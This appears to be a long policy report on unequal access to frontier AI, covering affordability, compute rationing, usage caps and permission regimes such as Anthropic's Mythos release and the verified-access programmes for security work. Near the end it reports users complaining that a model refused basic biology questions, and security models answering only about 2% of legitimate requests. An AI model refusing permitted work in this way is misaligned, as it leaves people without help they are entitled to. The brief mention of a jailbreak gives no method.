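Oosterlaken's reply uses one of Pogge's own examples, traffic lights that blind people can't use. Pogge imagines capability theorists offering blind people more resources to make up for their disability, whereas a resourcist would admit that the lights treat them unfairly and give them free guide dogs. Oosterlaken points out that a capability theorist could instead add sound to the lights. She also argues that Pogge can't explain what is unfair about the lights without the idea of capability, which he rejects.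 The lights are the same objects for everyone, but blind people can't use them to cross safely.

Much of what would help Daniel can be offered to everyone without assessing anyone, just as adding sound to a traffic light doesn't require testing anybody's eyesight. For example, a provider can build a good read-aloud feature and never ask who reads slowly. This answers much of the worry about intrusion and insult, but some people need individual help that costs money, and someone has to decide who gets it.

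The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson replies that capabilities can meet the demand for a public criterion because they are objective, unlike happiness. Outsiders can check whether a person is able to file an appeal more easily than they can check how content she is. Anderson also thinks capabilities reveal discrimination against disabled people better than resources do.

Kelleher defends capabilities too, but he thinks Pogge has a point about the people who would have to help. A resourcist can agree that a disabled person is worse off and that others ought to help, while denying that justice allows the state to force them to. Capability theorists therefore need to show that the duties they propose aren't unreasonably demanding. Kelleher proposes a limited requirement to provide enough, rather than a duty to make everyone's capabilities equal.

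Pogge's objection is much stronger against using capabilities to allocate AI than against using them to judge the results. A government could give everyone the same hours of AI use and then ask a sample of people to complete a few ordinary tasks. Many school systems do something similar: they fund schools mostly by the number of pupils, then test whether the pupils can read. If half the sample couldn't finish an appeal, the government would know that equal hours weren't enough, without needing a formula for Daniel. It would still have to choose the tasks and decide how much each matters. Sen admitted that weighing capabilities against one another is a serious problem and that the answer depends partly on the society.

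### A working definition of effective access

Suppose a person has reason to want a task done. They have effective access to frontier AI for that task if their actual circumstances allow them to use a service good enough to get it done, without an excessive burden, should they choose to.

The requirements that a service be good enough and that its burdens, including time and risk as well as money, be limited come from research on health care. Capability theory adds the freedom to choose and attention to a person's circumstances, including the help they can count on. If a librarian can reliably guide Daniel through his appeal, Daniel has effective access for that task. It also helps to consider several tasks together, since he may have time for any one of them but not for all.

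Having an account or legal permission isn't enough to meet this definition, and neither is heavy use or high satisfaction. Someone can have meaningful access even if they never use AI, or use it and don't succeed. A chatbot that refuses to help with fraud doesn't take away anything the person had good reason to want, although the same refusal might also block someone who is investigating fraud.

The definition describes a person's situation but doesn't specify who must improve it. Daniel lacks effective access for changing his rota, but his AI provider isn't to blame. The definition also doesn't include having any say over the AI system.

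## Cost: what a user pays relative to income

A $20 monthly subscription takes 10% of a $200 monthly income but only 0.4% of a $5,000 one, so whether it is affordable depends on income as well as price. Users also pay for a phone or laptop, mobile data and electricity, and they spend time checking the AI's output. Users of free plans may also have to view advertisements and let the company learn from their conversations.

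Suppose a tailor earns $200 a month for 160 hours of work, and each month she spends $2 on her phone (its price spread over its life), $10 on data, $1 on charging and $8 on an AI plan. That makes $21, or 10.5% of her income. If she also spends four hours a month checking the AI's work when she could have been earning $1.25 an hour, the full cost is $26, or 13%. A free plan would only reduce that to 9%.

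An architect who earns $5,000 for the same hours and buys the same things spends 0.4% of his income on them. His four hours of checking are worth $125, or 2.5% of his income. Checking takes the same share of the tailor's income, so only the cash costs take a larger share of hers.

If the tailor already owns a phone and buys data to talk to customers, AI adds only the cost of the plan and the checking. The full 13% applies to someone who isn't online yet.

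### Getting online

The UN Broadband Commission wants basic mobile data to cost no more than 2% of monthly national income per head. In Africa, one gigabyte cost about 5% of that income in 2023, according to World Bank figures that Agbeyangi and Lukose cite in *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026). Someone earning half the average would have paid about 10% of their income.

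Text chat needs very little data. Anthropic's *Pricing* page estimates that a 10-kilobyte web page contains about 2,500 tokens, or four bytes per token. At that rate, a gigabyte could carry 250,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, though in practice apps send a lot more than the bare text. Photos, voice and large files use more data, but the web pages an agent reads don't use any of the user's data if the agent runs on the provider's computers. The baker with the prepaid phone therefore pays mainly to be online at all, and another question to the chatbot adds almost nothing to the expense.

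Agbeyangi and Lukose also report that in several African markets the average person can't afford even an entry-level smartphone. South Africa and Mauritania have cut taxes on phones, while other governments still charge sales tax and import duties on them. Blackouts happen daily in much of West and Central Africa, and people without reliable power may have to pay someone to charge a phone. AI companies have little control over these costs.

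### What subscriptions cost

OpenAI sells five paid plans to individuals. The cheapest, Go, costs $8 a month in the United States, with local prices in some other markets (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide*, 2026). Plus costs $20 (OpenAI, *What is ChatGPT Plus?*), and the three Pro plans cost $100, $200 and $500 (OpenAI, *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*). Anthropic's Claude plans are similar, with a free plan, Pro at $20 and Max at $100 (IntuitionLabs, 2025, revised April 2026).

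The Broadband Commission's 2% target was set for data, but it also gives a rough idea of who can comfortably afford each AI plan.

| Plan | Monthly price | Share of a $200 income | Share of a $5,000 income | Monthly income at which it costs 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Claude Free | $0 | 0% | 0% | Any |
| ChatGPT Go | $8 | 4% | 0.16% | $400 |
| ChatGPT Plus, Claude Pro | $20 | 10% | 0.4% | $1,000 |
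| ChatGPT Pro 100, Claude Max | $100 | 50% | 2% | $5,000 |
| ChatGPT Pro 200 | $200 | 100% | 4% | $10,000 |
| ChatGPT Pro 500 | $500 | 250% | 10% | $25,000 |

Even 2% may be too much for a household that spends nearly everything on food and rent. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?* explains that customers in most countries pay in US dollars, so the plan gets more expensive whenever the local currency falls against the dollar, even if OpenAI doesn't change the price.

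A $20 plan doesn't always include a company's best model. Anthropic leaves Fable, its line for the most demanding work, out of the Pro plan's allowance, so subscribers who want it have to buy usage credits on top.

Many people who could pay choose not to. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey at Middlebury, an American liberal arts college, found that only 11.4% of students who used AI paid for any AI service. An earlier survey at Harvard found that 29.7% did. Free plans are presumably good enough for most of what these students do, although they have weaker models and tighter limits. If few people pay in a poor country, that is therefore weak evidence that they can't afford to. Researchers would have to ask whether people wanted to do something they couldn't do for free.

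### What one task costs

Subscriptions hide the cost of individual tasks, but anyone who buys tokens directly can work it out:

Share of income = (tokens per task × price per token × tasks per month) ÷ monthly income

A task that used 2 million tokens at $10 per million would cost $20. Running it once a month would take 10% of the tailor's income and 0.4% of the architect's, the same as a Plus subscription.

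Companies charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest general model on the list, at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output. Anthropic charged the same for Claude Fable 5.2. Neither price list has a lower rate for poorer countries, so a Nairobi company that builds an app on one of these models pays what a New York company pays.

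At each step, an agent typically rereads its instructions, the documents it has found and its own earlier work, so most of its input is repeated. Suppose an agent completes the baker's grant application in 25 steps, reading an average of 76,000 tokens and writing 4,000 at each one. That makes 1.9 million tokens of input and 100,000 of output, again 2 million in all. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the job costs $19.20, or 9.6% of a $200 income and 0.38% of a $5,000 one.

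Caching lowers the bill a lot because the provider stores text that the model has already processed and charges less when the model reads it again. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to store text for GPT-6.2 Astra and $0.40 per million to reuse it. If 150,000 of the agent's input tokens are new and the other 1.75 million are repeats, the application costs $6.20. The table applies the same assumptions to cheaper models, using OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices.

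| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost without caching | Cost with caching | Cached cost as share of $200 | Cached cost as share of $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $19.20 | $6.20 | 3.1% | 0.12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $9.60 | $3.10 | 1.6% | 0.06% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $4.80 | $1.55 | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.24 | $0.09 | 0.04% | 0.002% |

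Few things would save the baker more money here than choosing a cheaper model. But the table assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens and finishes the job. If Luna saves the baker six dollars but writes a budget that doesn't add up, the baker may lose the grant.

Some work by agents is less expensive. Anthropic gives the example of an hour-long coding session with Claude Opus 5.5 that uses 65,000 tokens and costs 58 cents, including eight cents for running the session. People who can wait also pay less, since both companies halve the token price for work they can process in batches. But Anthropic doesn't offer that discount on the agents it hosts, because they work interactively.

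### Why bills can rise while prices fall

In October 2025, Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1. Thirteen months later, it charged $4 and $20 for Claude Opus 5.5, or 73% less. OpenAI priced GPT-6 Sol at half the rate of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the newer model is at least as good and doesn't need many more tokens for the same work, a given level of ability has become much cheaper. Users have to switch models to save money, since Anthropic still listed Opus 4.1 at its old price in November 2026.

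But the work people ask for changes. Suppose the baker asked Opus 4.1 for advice on his application in October 2025. With 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the exchange would have cost about 10 cents. If he now has Claude Fable 5.2 complete the application in the 25 steps described above, he pays $5.85 even with caching. Although the price per token is 47% lower, his bill is 56 times as high. He gets a lot more for his money, but only if he can afford the larger bill.

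Harder tasks use more tokens because the model has more to read, try out and check. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (Wu and Deng, 2026) cites research finding that answer quality can depend heavily on how many tokens go into reasoning, search and verification. Developers who use OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* can choose among five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max. OpenAI generally charges the same per token at every level, so any extra cost comes from using more tokens.

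Documents also add to the cost. Anthropic estimates that a 500-kilobyte research paper is about 125,000 tokens, so reading it once with Claude Fable 5.2 costs a dollar. Reading it with Claude Haiku 5.5, the company's cheapest current model, costs about six cents.

Users also have difficulty predicting the bill. OpenAI warns subscribers that similar tasks can use different amounts of their allowance, depending on context, reasoning and tools. Wu and Deng note that some of the reasoning may be hidden, which makes it hard for users to see how their tokens were used. If a $6 job turns out to cost $12, the architect will hardly notice, but the extra $6 is more than half a day's pay for the tailor.

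### Paying with attention and data

In January 2026, OpenAI announced tests of ads for free and Go users in the United States and promised to keep Plus and Pro ad-free. Two days later, its *AI for self empowerment* (2026) described free ChatGPT as "supported by advertising". According to Fritz AI's *ChatGPT Pricing in 2026* (2026), free users and American Go subscribers were seeing ads by April. In October, however, OpenAI's help page for Go still described ads on that plan as something the company might test.

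OpenAI may use what Plus and Go subscribers write to improve its models unless they opt out. Paying $20 a month for Plus to avoid ads therefore doesn't automatically keep a user's conversations private.

Advertising helps people on low incomes because they can use the service without paying cash. The tailor can have as many text chats as the architect. But advertisers usually pay less to reach people who have little to spend, so ads may bring in the least money where people most need a free service. Ad revenue can more plausibly cover a chat that costs a fraction of a cent than an agent that costs $6 every time it fills in an application.

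### How small firms in Kenya and Nigeria handle the cost

*Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 27 people at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, conducted between July and October 2023. Many of them used several AI tools. One used ChatGPT 3.5, whose training data ended around September 2021, and turned to Bing Chat or Google for anything current. A trainer in the power sector relied on Bing for the pictures and diagrams in his slides. The researchers, who work for Microsoft, present this switching mostly as matching tools to tasks, but switching also let people fill the gaps in a free tool without paying for a better one.

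Others considered paying for a particular purpose. A sales and marketing lead was willing to pay temporarily for help with presentations. The co-founder of an IT company considered the time it would save: "if it's gonna save me eighty hours, why not?"

How quickly a subscription pays for itself depends on what the user's time is worth. The architect recovers the price of a $20 plan once it has saved him 39 minutes. The tailor needs to save 16 hours, and she gains cash only if she can fill them with paid work. She also has to risk two days' pay before she knows whether the tool will help. The head of an outdoor recreation company in the study paid for a month and then stopped because the output didn't sound original and training the system took too long.

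Checking answers used up some of the time that people saved. A financial consultant said that two-hour tasks now took thirty or forty minutes, but also described checking every answer before using it. One law firm had its librarian compare legislation with the official Gazette. A sales lead found that the links ChatGPT gave as sources led nowhere, and had to look for real ones. Comparing several free tools also takes time, so people who do this to avoid a subscription may be spending extra time to save money.

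The study has only a few comments about cost, and both prices and models have changed a lot since 2023. It also recruited only people who had used AI for work at least three times a week for six months, so it left out anyone who never started using AI because it was too expensive. *AI and the Future of Work in Africa White Paper* (2024) says paid subscriptions are likely to be out of reach for many African workers, but doesn't estimate how many.

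### Will falling prices be enough?

For simple tasks, the price of AI itself is already a small part of the problem. The tailor can have a letter explained for free, and a job of 2 million tokens costs her pennies if GPT-6 Luna can do it. More demanding work may become affordable too. If she used GPT-6.2 Astra four times a month for a job like the grant application, she would pay $24.80 a month, or 12.4% of her income. If the price halved every year, her monthly cost would fall below 2% of her income in under three years.

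Even if AI were free, her phone, data and charging would still cost $13 a month, or 6.5% of her income. Bringing the cost of her data down to the Broadband Commission's 2% target would save her $6 a month, nearly as much as a free Go subscription would. For people who are still offline, cheaper data and phones would help far more than another cut in the price of tokens.

The best service can get more expensive even as token prices fall. OpenAI's most expensive plan for individuals cost $200 a month in January 2026 and $500 by October, though the company had also added a $100 plan. In July, Anthropic stopped including Claude Fable 5 in its $20 plan and began to charge for it separately. Providers have good reason to charge more for the best service, since the heaviest users cost them much more. OpenAI reports that its typical power user uses seven times as much computing power as its typical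 user.

Whether the tailor needs the best service depends on what she wants to do. A model that explains a tax letter well today will probably explain it just as well in three years, for less money. But if she is bidding for a contract to make school uniforms, her competitors may be using a better agent by the time she can afford today's best one.

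## Compute: how much AI work a user can command

Even people who can afford AI can't always get as much work out of it as they want, because a provider has a limited number of chips and new data centres take years to plan and build. When too many people want answers at once, the provider has to decide whose requests to run, on which model and for how long.

### How providers ration inference compute

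The simplest way to limit use is a cap on messages, such as fifty every three hours. Users can easily track it, but it measures computation crudely, because a message saying "thanks" counts as much as a request to compare two leases. A cap on tokens matches computation more closely, but users struggle to predict how much they can do before reaching it.

The period a usage cap covers matters as well as its size. A weekly cap limits the total cost of serving each user, while a five-hour cap stops people from using a whole week's allowance at the same busy time. The shorter cap is hard on anyone who has to work in one block. If Daniel, the warehouse worker, saved all his AI work for Saturday afternoon, he could run out at three o'clock with most of his week's allowance unused.

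A provider can switch a request to a smaller model instead of turning it away. The user still gets an answer, but may not notice the change. Someone halfway through a tax appeal might trust the smaller model's calculations because the larger model got the earlier ones right.

A provider can also limit how long a model reasons before it answers, or how much text it can consider at once. Less reasoning makes little difference to a recipe, but it can lead to errors throughout a budget in which each figure depends on the one before. A model that cannot consider all of a long contract at once may miss a clause on page two.

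Slower queues let a provider move some requests out of busy periods, though they don't reduce the computation required. A thirty-second delay barely matters in a chat, but for an agent that works in 25 steps, the same delay at every step adds over twelve minutes.

A provider can limit how many agents a user runs at once. Suppose twenty jobs each take an agent an hour. A user with one agent waits twenty hours for all the results, while a user with twenty agents waits one hour, although both use the same number of tokens.

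### What ChatGPT users get in December 2026

Free users of OpenAI's chatbot can send text messages without limit, but OpenAI still limits image generation, voice and other features (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send*). Daniel reads slowly and would rather talk to the AI, so he would reach the voice limit, which a fast reader might never notice.

Plus subscribers have had less predictable limits. According to *Bad news* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI removed the five-hour caps on ChatGPT Work and Codex after releasing GPT-5.6, then restored them on 25 August for Plus subscribers but not for Pro subscribers. The company wanted to manage its computing resources while keeping weekly allowances generous.

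OpenAI began to combine the allowances for ChatGPT and Codex in December, as its *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits* explains. "Instant" chat doesn't count towards the shared allowance. Subscribers who run out can wait, upgrade or buy credits.

| Plan | What the user gets | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Unlimited text chat | Caps on images, voice and some other features |
| Plus | Instant chat outside the allowance, and a token allowance for everything else in ChatGPT and Codex | A five-hour cap within the weekly allowance |
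| Pro 100 and Pro 200 | The same arrangement with more usage, and more on Pro 200 than on Pro 100 | No Ultrafast, the high-speed option for the Astra model |
| Pro 500 | The largest allowance of the three Pro plans, and Ultrafast | Usage still counts towards an allowance |

OpenAI expected most users to wait no more often than before. But TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* (2026) reported that one subscriber had complained on Reddit of using a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes. At that rate, the allowance would last 28 minutes, followed by a wait of about four and a half hours, though one subscriber's experience may not be typical.

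The same price can also buy less over time. OpenAI reduced the allowance for new Pro 200 subscribers and let existing ones keep theirs until 29 October, while the price stayed at $200. It explained that its models had become more efficient. If a newer model does the same job with fewer tokens, subscribers may lose nothing, but they largely have to trust OpenAI that it does.

### Availability, quality and quantity

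The gap between a user with a capped chat and one who can run many agents is part of what Sharp and colleagues call agentic inequality, the differences in power and outcomes that may come from unequal access to AI agents. Their framework covers whether a person can get an agent at all, how good it is, and how many the person can use.

The availability of AI agents depends on scaffolding as well as models. Scaffolding is the software that connects a model to tools and keeps it working through a task. According to one account, good scaffolding is still complex and comes from only a few providers.

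Quality consists of intelligence, speed, reliability, tool use and disposition. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality. A clever agent that can't connect to the grant funder's website can tell the baker what to type, but he has to fill in the form himself. Disposition is how an agent tends to behave, and the best one depends on the job. An aggressive agent might get a good price from a flour supplier but offend the bakery's customers.

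Agents differ most from earlier technology in quantity. A better oven lets a baker make more bread, but he still has to be there. Twenty agents could look for grants, chase unpaid invoices and compare suppliers while he sleeps. Sharp and colleagues therefore compare using many agents to directing a workforce. If the baker had only one agent, a bakery chain could put a separate agent on each of sixty grants while his was still working on one. The chain's agents might also negotiate directly with his, so the outcome could depend more on the agents than on either owner's bargaining skill.

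Someone also has to manage the agents by dividing up the work, noticing when two of them contradict each other, and deciding which results to use. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that just over 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point in a week. The others may not need that many, may not be able to afford them, or may find one agent enough to supervise. So not everyone with a low limit would benefit from a higher one.

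### Where more computation stops helping

A user can use extra inference compute for longer reasoning, repeated attempts or more agents. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which performance on complex tasks improved as researchers added agents, with larger gains on harder tasks. They also cite evidence that teams of agents working in parallel could finish sooner without losing accuracy.

A simple calculation shows why the gains shrink. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of producing a correct budget, and each attempt is independent of the others. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

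1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Attempts | Chance of at least one correct budget |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 8 | 83% |
| 16 | 97% |
| 32 | 99.9% |

The first seven extra attempts add 63 percentage points. Going from 16 attempts to 32 adds less than three points and doubles the bill.

Real attempts are less independent than this. If a model misunderstands the sales tax rules, all 32 copies may make the same mistake. Sharp and colleagues report that each added agent can contribute much less when the agents are very alike, because their work increasingly overlaps. Agents that use different models, prompts or tools can do better, and several weaker ones sometimes outperform one stronger agent. Solaiman and colleagues mention attempts to match a stronger model by combining many calls to weaker ones, but note research has found limits to this.

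Someone also has to recognise the correct budget. A programmer can often run tests that reject bad code automatically, so extra attempts help her a lot. If the baker has 32 budgets but can't check them and picks one at random, his chance of choosing a correct one is still 20%. More compute would help him only if he also had a reliable way to check the results, such as a program that tests the sums or a friend who keeps accounts.

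Better models can reduce how much computation a task needs. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued, sixteen attempts a year from now would cost little more than one does today. The estimate is based on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill, so the cost of other work, such as preparing a good grant application, may not fall as fast.

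### How much OpenAI's own researchers use

Employees of an AI company can use far more AI than its customers can. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day, valued at the prices developers pay. The top tenth used more than $7,000 each. Its follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), put the median at $2,400 a day. This use has recently grown fast (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*), and some researchers were reportedly using up to $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

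The $2,400 worth of AI that the median researcher uses in a day would pay for 387 of the baker's applications, at $6.20 each with caching, or ten years of ChatGPT Plus. The comparison with ChatGPT Plus exaggerates the gap in computation, since a subscription can include more AI than its price would buy by the token, and OpenAI doesn't have to pay its own list prices. But the median researcher's use comes to $48,000 over twenty working days, almost ten times what a $500 plan would provide even if it included $5,000 worth of tokens.

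People outside the company can buy this much computation if they have the money. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes how Peter Steinberger, who created the OpenClaw agent software, ran 100 coding agents for a month at about $13,000 each. Even an optimised version would have cost $3,000 per agent. Providers design subscriptions for people typing at human speed, so they would lose money running that many agents for a flat monthly fee.

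OpenAI's researchers get a lot of labour for the money. By mid-August, their agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, or about 25 hours of agent time for each day a person worked. Before June, the agents' total running time was still below the humans' working time.

But the results haven't grown in proportion. OpenAI found that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. OpenAI's earlier report found that in more than half of successful four- to eight-hour tasks, a person had to intervene at least once. Researchers still have to choose the work and help agents that get stuck, so spending four times as much on AI won't make them four times as productive.

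People other than programmers also use AI heavily. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. These employees work alongside the people who build the tools, so a small law firm might find fewer uses for the same allowance.

### What it takes to run an open-weight model

A person who runs a model on their own machine doesn't have to worry about a provider's caps, but needs enough memory to hold it. The basic calculation is:

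Memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, so it takes up 405 gigabytes at one byte per parameter and 810 at two. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues calculated that the one-byte version needed at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. The two-byte version needed eleven, or twelve to handle the longest documents the model could accept. The recommended setup for DeepSeek v3 was eight H200 chips, which have more memory and together cost $256,000, not including servers.

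Open-weight models have since become bigger, but compression has offset much of the increase. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in mid-2025, has a trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 500 gigabytes. Solaiman and colleagues suggest allowing about 20% more memory to run a model, which brings the total to 600 gigabytes, or five H200s. These would cost $160,000 at the early-2025 price of $32,000 per chip. At one byte per parameter, the model would need nine chips, costing $288,000. Serving many people at once or working with long documents would require more.

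Such a machine is too expensive for a baker who needs help with a grant application, but a university or a group of libraries might buy one. Spread over four years and 500 regular users, $160,000 comes to about 22 cents per user per day, plus electricity, servers and staff. The buyer would have to ration access itself, since it would have only one machine and its users might all want it at the same time.

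Smaller models need much less memory. By early 2025, people could run an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's reasoning model on a personal computer. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model of that size needs about five gigabytes of memory, which many ordinary laptops have. Developers make such models by training them to imitate larger ones, and both this training method and compression can reduce quality.

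How far freely available models trail the frontier depends on the measure, but the gap in time seems fairly short. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concluded that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. The smallest models, which run on phones, probably trail by more.

A delay of a few months does no harm to someone who wants a letter explained, but it can make a big difference to what agents can do. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of its two- to four-hour research tasks without help in March 2026, and twice that share in October. Even with a model as good as last year's best, a laptop owner can probably run only one or two copies, and slowly, while a company can rent enough chips to run hundreds.

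### Where the computers are

The United States hosts an estimated 50% to 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026). It has only about 4% of the world's people, so its capacity per person is more than twenty times that of the rest of the world.

Data centres in the United States serve people all over the world, so the location of the chips doesn't determine who uses them. The total supply could also be much larger. Litowitz and colleagues calculate that the electricity American AI used in 2024 could have produced 44,500 tokens a day for every person on Earth if all of it had gone to inference. In mid-2024, people used an average of about 125 tokens a day. They infer that the shortage was of installed hardware, not energy.

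An equal share of 44,500 tokens a day would let the baker run his two-million-token grant application once every 45 days. The estimate for 2028, which assumes no improvement in efficiency, is 225,000 tokens a day, or one application every nine days. He could probably run it more often, because the calculation uses the energy needed to write a token, and an agent mostly rereads text, which takes less energy. But tokens are not shared equally, and one researcher's agents can use more in a day than thousands of these shares combined.

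The uneven distribution matters most when supply is short or interrupted. A country that depends on computers abroad can lose service if an undersea cable breaks, if a provider gives priority to other customers, or if a foreign government restricts sales. Data centres at home reduce some of these risks, but they need reliable electricity and may still depend on imported chips.

A government that used AI to help people claim benefits could reserve capacity with a foreign provider or run an open-weight model on its own machines. The foreign provider would probably offer a better model, but the government's own would keep working if the provider withdrew. Either way, the government would have to pay for enough capacity to handle the busiest days, such as those just before a deadline, and leave some of it idle the rest of the year.

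## Permission: who is allowed to use the strongest models

A person can have the money, the skills and a provider with spare chips, and still be unable to use a model because its developer, a government, a school or an employer doesn't allow it. Some of these restrictions keep people from using AI at all, while others limit them to an older model, or to a new one that is blocked from helping with certain subjects.

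### Who can say no

If a company hasn't released a model, only its staff and the outsiders it invites can use it. For released models, developers set minimum ages and publish lists of the countries they serve. In 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms required users to be at least 18, while OpenAI's allowed teenagers 13 and older with a parent's permission. A 16-year-old handling paperwork for a sick parent could therefore use ChatGPT but not Claude.

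In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. A district may reasonably want children to learn to write essays before they have AI write for them. But students with a laptop at home can still use AI there, so the bans most restrict those whose only computer belongs to the school.

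Employers can also lose access, and their staff then lose it at work, however responsibly they used the model. In February 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, the label meant that the department and its partners could no longer use Anthropic's products, including Claude.

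### How Anthropic released Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a general-purpose model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The company considered the model so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic shared it with the launch partners of a programme called Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and with over 40 other organisations. A week later OpenAI expanded its own scheme for security work, in which more thoroughly verified users got more powerful tools. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) called OpenAI's approach the less restrictive of the two.

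In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners could affect more than 100 million people. A water company with 50,000 customers would struggle to qualify on those grounds. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new participants, so outsiders couldn't check how it had applied its criteria.

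Anthropic also wrote on 2 June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos. When someone asked Fable about certain risky topics, a weaker model answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes in response to harmless requests. The share could be much higher for some users, such as biology students.

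On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic shut the models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. The company believed the concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and thought the demonstration had turned up only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but the government hadn't published evidence that would let anyone else judge.

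Access returned in stages. The government let over 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again in late June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic promised to show future frontier models to federal authorities before release. It also added guardrails to Fable, and some users soon complained that the model refused basic biology questions.

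Since October, security workers have been able to apply for Mythos under published rules. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program sets out three levels of access. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware. They need a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The middle level is for organisations that have permission to test systems by attacking them. The highest is for testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews every application for it with the US government.

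### Who can use the current models

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The pause will last until Anthropic has better systems for flagging harm, according to Crossmap News' *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026).

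Amodei also delayed the training of the next model from November to January. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that this doesn't affect the models people already have. Because the pause covers general release, Anthropic could still use a new model internally or share it with selected partners, as it did with Mythos. The public might then fall further behind the people who have access. Anthropic has promised one small limit on itself, which is to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

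The table shows who can use the main current models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its sources are Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026).

| Model | Who can use it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | All users, though Pro subscribers have to buy usage credits | Safeguards on cybersecurity and biology |
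| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | The general public | Safeguards block most cybersecurity work, except for verified users |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Security workers and life scientists whom Anthropic has vetted | Security workers can't apply from the Free plan |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users of ChatGPT Work and Codex, and developers through the API | The launch list doesn't include the Free or Go plans |
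| OpenAI's models with fewer refusals for security work | Users approved for its Daybreak programme | Identity checks, continuous monitoring and a hardware security key |

Even approved users may gain little. it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* reported a test in which the standard GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of the security requests and the version for Daybreak's Blue tier answered about 2%. An earlier specialist model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, answered 57.3%. A tester who relies on such requests could pass every identity check for the Blue tier and still get almost none of them answered.

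### Export controls on models and chips

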